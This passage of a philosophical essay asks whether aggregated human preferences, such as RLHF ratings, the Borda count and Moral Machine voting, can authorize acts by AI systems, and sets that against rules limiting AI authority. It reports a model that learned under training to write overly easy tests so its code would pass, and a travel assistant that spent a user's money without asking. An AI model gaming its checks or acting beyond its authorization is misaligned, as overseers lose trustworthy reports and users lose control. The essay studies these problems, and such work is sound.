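| B: offers to change it | 0.41 | 40% | 32% | 7% |
| C: explains how to change it | 0 | 40% | 21% | 2% |

One rater in four thought it better to ask before spending the money, but after strong training the assistant hardly ever asks.

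It's unclear what the other three approved. They read about something the assistant had supposedly already done. One may have liked the earlier arrival, another the short reply, and a third may have thought the assistant was entitled to spend £12. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters usually give a narrower judgment than the word "preference" suggests. They answer the question the company asks, such as how helpful a reply is or how well it follows instructions. They don't say which reply would be best all things considered, let alone what the assistant may do.

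The difference between endorsing an outcome and authorizing an act matters less if the system only writes answers, because writing the answer is the whole act and the rater has seen it. The rater of a travel assistant sees only a sentence about a purchase, and the £12 it costs isn't the rater's money. The user may have authorized the purchase by asking to arrive earlier, just as clients often authorize an agent's steps by setting a goal, but approval from 75% of a group of strangers can't authorize it for her.

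The later stages move further from anything people have judged. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalize from a small group of raters to everyone else, as well as to replies nobody rated and requests nobody made during training. During the last stage, the system may settle on behavior that scores well but no rater has seen.

### One score for people who disagree

Conitzer and colleagues complained that fitting a single score to people who disagree combines their preferences in an opaque way. The method is now better understood. According to Halpern and colleagues, if there are plenty of comparisons and the reward model can give each reply any score, it ranks the replies by how often they win against a randomly chosen rival. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. The ranking takes this form because the best fit makes each reply's predicted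 average win rate equal to its actual one.

An example from Conitzer and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of rule can matter. Twenty-three people rank three options:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another. Z wins with 25 points, Y gets 24 and X gets 20. Yet only six of the 23 people put Z first, and 13 prefer Y to Z. An instant runoff eliminates Z and elects X. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and a third rule resolves this cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, which elects Y.

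Halpern and colleagues also discuss choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture would beat the result on average. For these 23 people, the probabilities would be 27% for X, 64% for Y and 9% for Z. This method might suit a chatbot that gets the same controversial question a million times, but it would be a strange way to make a single decision such as whether to push a man off a bridge.

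The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the list also includes a paraphrase of Y, and everyone is indifferent between the two versions, so each gets half a point per person from that comparison. Y now has 35.5 points and Z has 35, so Y wins. The system's objective has changed because a program phrased one answer in two ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide what counts as resemblance.

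Real reward models can even contradict a group's unanimous preference. Suppose a model can score answers only by their length. Everyone prefers a 10-word answer to an 11-word answer whose extra word is wrong, and everyone prefers a good 100-word answer to both. The best fit to these preferences gives longer answers higher scores, so the 11-word answer outranks the 10-word one. Actual models use far more information than length, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that the problem can arise in richer models too. Premise 2 of the argument for the push, that a group endorses what its members endorse, looked safest when everyone agreed, but a system trained this way may not satisfy it even then.

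More importantly for authorization, comparisons don't record what each person has at stake. If 60 onlookers prefer the push and three people prefer that the robot stay still, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the push ln 20, or about 3.0, above staying still, whether the three are all passers-by or one of them is the man on the bridge. Comparisons also don't record how much the choice matters to each person, so a group that hardly cares can produce the same data as one that is bitterly divided. Asking each person for two comparisons would reveal more about strength of feeling under some conditions, but not whose body or money is at stake.

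There is a serious theoretical case for combining preferences all the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace it to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that an AI system and every person rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the system prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

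U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

So a designer who accepts those modest-sounding assumptions can argue only about the weights. But the unanimity assumption is ex ante Pareto, and the two duelists who each expected to win are a reason to doubt it when people's beliefs differ. Also, x stands for an outcome, so the theorem constrains which outcomes a system should prefer. A deontologist can accept all of it and still deny that the system may do whatever brings about the top-ranked outcome.

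### A car that follows 1.3 million people

Some researchers have proposed using people's preferences about outcomes to choose acts directly. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) designed a system for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. They used data from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million visitors had made 18 million comparisons between pairs of accidents, each time choosing the outcome they preferred.

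The system works in four steps:

1. Visitors compare pairs of accidents.
2. A program estimates how much weight each visitor gives to each feature of an accident.
3. It averages the visitors' weights.
4. In an emergency, the car scores its options with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

Suppose the average weights were −1.0 for each adult killed and −1.4 for each child, and no other feature mattered. If the car's only options are to kill two adult passengers or one child crossing the road, the options score −2.0 and −1.4, so it hits the child.

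The calculation would be the same whether the car was already heading for the child or had to swerve to hit her. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each option by whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as female doctors, elderly men and dogs. None of these features records whether the car turns. Visitors could see its path in the pictures, so some of them may have been judging the swerve, but the model can't represent the view that steering into someone is worse than failing to steer away.

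The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when the car had two options and 95.1% of the time when it had ten. But this tests only the averaging. In simulations where each voter made 30 comparisons, the individual models led to the right group choice 84.3% of the time, and visitors to Moral Machine made only about 14 comparisons each.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, with the averaged model, it doesn't matter which of the common voting rules the car uses, because the option with the highest score at least ties for first place under all of them. This doesn't avoid the trouble with X, Y and Z, because the important choice came in step 3, when the program replaced 1.3 million sets of weights with one.

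The proposal would use the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed, the law doesn't settle what to do, and the car must still do something. Following a million people may then be better than following one engineer's hunch, since individual errors may cancel out. That is a good reason to consult the voters as advisers, but they can't waive the child's claim not to be hit. If hitting her is permissible in the emergency, it would be equally permissible without a vote.

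The same method is much easier to justify in another project that Noothigattu and colleagues mention. The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue has to choose which of several hundred organizations should receive each donation of food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients, many of them making up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. No food pantry owns the donation beforehand, and the nonprofit is entitled to decide where it goes. It can therefore authorize a program to decide in its place.

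### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps the trouble is that designers rely on what people happen to say. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should be guided by "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, to the extent that our wishes would then agree.

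In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he puts the proposal in terms of what existing people would want the AI to *do*. This distinguishes it from the Moral Machine system. Fully informed people would know that the five survive only if the robot pushes someone, and they could want the robot not to push. The proposal therefore avoids the mistake of the pollster who asked only about the number of survivors.

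Yudkowsky would also require more agreement for the AI to force the future into a narrow path than to rule a narrow path out. The AI should be cautious about a "yes" and pay close attention to a "no". He imagines that our distant future selves value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent one to stop anybody from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes are too contradictory or too hard to predict, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

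These precautions go well beyond majority rule, but they don't give anyone a veto. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The man on the bridge is one person among billions, however strongly he objects. He is safe only if enough other people, once better informed, would want the AI to respect his refusal, which they might. A consequentialist might add that if even a wiser humanity wouldn't protect him, it is hard to see why its AI should.

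The deeper difficulty is that nobody has agreed. Ronald Dworkin's objection about the painting applies here too, since a buyer has no right to take a painting just because its owner would sell it if better informed. Yudkowsky accepts something similar between people, writing that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. But he thinks different precautions apply to a genie, which shouldn't grant Fred a wish that will kill him just because Fred insists. That seems right, but it only justifies refusing the wish, which requires no permission. The genie would still need permission to impose something on Fred over his protests.

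Extrapolation also requires deciding which changes count as growth. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people as they would be if they "had grown up farther together", but different ways of growing up could produce people who approve of opposite things. So their approval can't show that the AI chose the right way, as with the man in the locked clinic. Yudkowsky tries to limit the problem by giving less weight to wishes that people's present selves would find hard to understand.

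### Asking about the act

A more modest idea is to have people judge each action before the system takes it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, suggested in 2014 that designers build "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate rather than searching for the one with the best results. An overseer who wants the five to live can then still give the push a low rating.

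An overseer can rate an act highly without permitting it. If the agent can only push one man or push two, an overseer who would forbid both may still rate pushing one higher. The agent therefore needs the option of doing nothing, and a rule against any act rated below some minimum. Permission also depends on who the overseer is, since he can authorize the use of his own money and perhaps his employer's, but not the sacrifice of a stranger's life.

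In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of a related training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In one, a language model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model if its program passed its own tests, so the model learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA instead based the reward for writing the tests on an overseer's opinion of them, regardless of whether the program later passed, so the model had nothing to gain from making them easy.

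Köbis and colleagues found that people would turn a dial toward profit but seldom write down the lie that profit required. MONA addresses this weakness of goals by making the overseer look at the step itself. However, a system trained this way can't learn a good plan unless the overseer can recognize its steps as good, and it may do worse than one free to discover what works. MONA ensures that someone has judged the act but doesn't settle how he should judge it. An overseer who approves steps because he foresees a good result may also approve the push.

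### Limits and roles

Designers can also restrict what a system does, whatever result it is pursuing. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to stay within what the people they work for have asked and authorized them to do. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic explains that these restrict Claude's own actions and aren't goals for it to promote. Claude must never help to build such a weapon, but the prohibition doesn't require it to do whatever would prevent other people from building one. Such a prohibition is very close to a constraint in Portmore's sense.

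OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses permission more explicitly. Under the September 2025 version, an agent and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" when the task is ambiguous or the stakes are high. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects it may cause and when it must stop to ask. The travel assistant's user might allow it to spend up to £20 on changing her ticket but not to cancel her hotel.

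Both documents are closer to the law of implied authority than to the Moral Machine system. They start from what a particular person has asked for, and neither treats a result's popularity as permission to bring it about. However, a model may not always follow written rules.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base such rules on the system's social role. In their view, an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting its user's choices and refusing to harm others for the user's sake. A self-driving car has a different role and should follow the rules of the road. The people affected should negotiate these standards, and the system should follow them instead of maximizing combined preferences.

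An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separates endorsement from authorization. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The company now knows what users would enjoy, but the researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, because the users are expressing a wish about something that belongs to other people.

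Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a single scale for comparing all outcomes. That is plausible for rules such as "don't spend more than the user allowed", but less so when the standard itself is in dispute, as it would be if the town and the farmer had to negotiate when the gate may open. They answer that people who disagree can often use separate systems, provided that neither system does much harm to outsiders. Where real agreement would take too long, they would let a system follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. The objection to Yudkowsky's proposal applies here too, although guessing what a user's instructions were meant to cover is far less ambitious than guessing what all of humanity would want.

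### Who can give a binding answer

If a proposed act is outside the system's agreed scope, somebody else has to decide. AI might help them by summarizing what the public wants, perhaps more accurately than an election does. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss systems that collect people's opinions in their own words, draft statements that many of them might accept, and predict how each person would rate the drafts. They think such systems can help people discover common ground, but they warn strongly against making the results binding.

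One of Revel and Pénigaud's reasons is that voters know an election gives each person one vote. Hardly anyone can check how a language model turns thousands of comments into a summary, so people can't give informed consent to the procedure. Another reason is that citizens can hold a minister accountable by asking for an explanation of a decision and helping to vote the minister out. They can't hold a model accountable, though it can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision. Revel and Pénigaud also fear that people would stop questioning a system they believed to be wiser than themselves, and a public that doesn't dare to disagree can't enforce the conditions on which authority depends.

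They add that there may be no group behind the result. The members of a citizens' assembly meet, argue for months, and put their names to a proposal, and they can take responsibility for it. People who each type their opinions into a program on their own don't form such a group.

A critic could reply that elections are crude and politicians often avoid blame. Revel and Pénigaud accept that voting gives only an imperfect picture of what people want, but its advantage is that people can contest it. Their argument also allows a parliament to read an AI summary and adopt its recommendation after a debate. The recommendation would then be binding because parliament had passed it.

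The floodgate council could make a similar arrangement. An AI system that found the three old resolutions in the minutes could tell the councillors that they seem to imply opening the gate, describe what would happen to the farm, and notify the farmer, rather than opening the gate itself. The councillors would then discover that none of them accepts all three premises. If they still voted to open the gate, the farmer would know who had authorized it and therefore whom to sue.

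### The costs of asking

Asking people about acts brings in their biases about acts. Someone may reject a vaccine or a floodgate because she dislikes making something happen. This omission bias may be stronger in a language model that stands in for the overseer than in the overseer herself. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that developers who train systems on observed preferences build human biases into them. Collecting more data doesn't reduce most of these biases.

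Rodemann and colleagues think people are better at stating principles than at following them, so they would rather have people write principles down. A principle could require a system to give consistent answers when someone rewords a question, but it can't settle whether the preference for omissions is a bias. A designer who writes "treat acts and omissions alike" has sided with Bennett against Quinn, and one who writes the opposite has sided with Quinn.

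Refusing to act also harms people. If the system waits for the council while the river rises, the townspeople lose their homes, and they didn't agree to that any more than the farmer agreed to lose hers. A defender of authorization can answer that the council should decide publicly, in advance, when the gate may open and how much the town will pay for the damage. The system could then act within seconds on a rule that an accountable body has adopted. Some emergencies won't be covered, and for those the system's designers have to choose whether it should wait or do what seems best. People will sometimes die because of either choice.

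Delay is a problem in ordinary work too. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps a day and its user needs a minute to consider each one. She would spend five hours a day giving permission, and would probably soon start approving steps without reading them. If the agent asks only about the 5% of steps that spend money, affect outsiders or can't be undone, she has 15 decisions a day and can give each some thought. But the agent then has to recognize those steps, and it will sometimes be wrong.

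The developers' own authority is also open to question. If 1.3 million visitors to a website have no mandate to direct a car, a few dozen employees of an AI company hardly have a better one. Conitzer and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers described writing their first constitution in a "fairly ad-hoc way". Some developers have tried consulting the public, but someone still has to choose whom to consult and how to combine what they say. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution that draws on many people's principles is itself a product of aggregation.

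The objection is strongest when a company's rules permit its system to do something to people who haven't agreed to it. It is weaker when the rules forbid something, because a company doesn't need a mandate to have its system refuse, just as a bystander doesn't need one to refuse to push a man off a bridge. But if the town has hired the company to operate its floodgate, keeping the gate shut is no longer just a private refusal, because the company has taken on a duty to the town. The company's own rules don't give it the authority to decide how much the farmer must lose for it to fulfill that duty.
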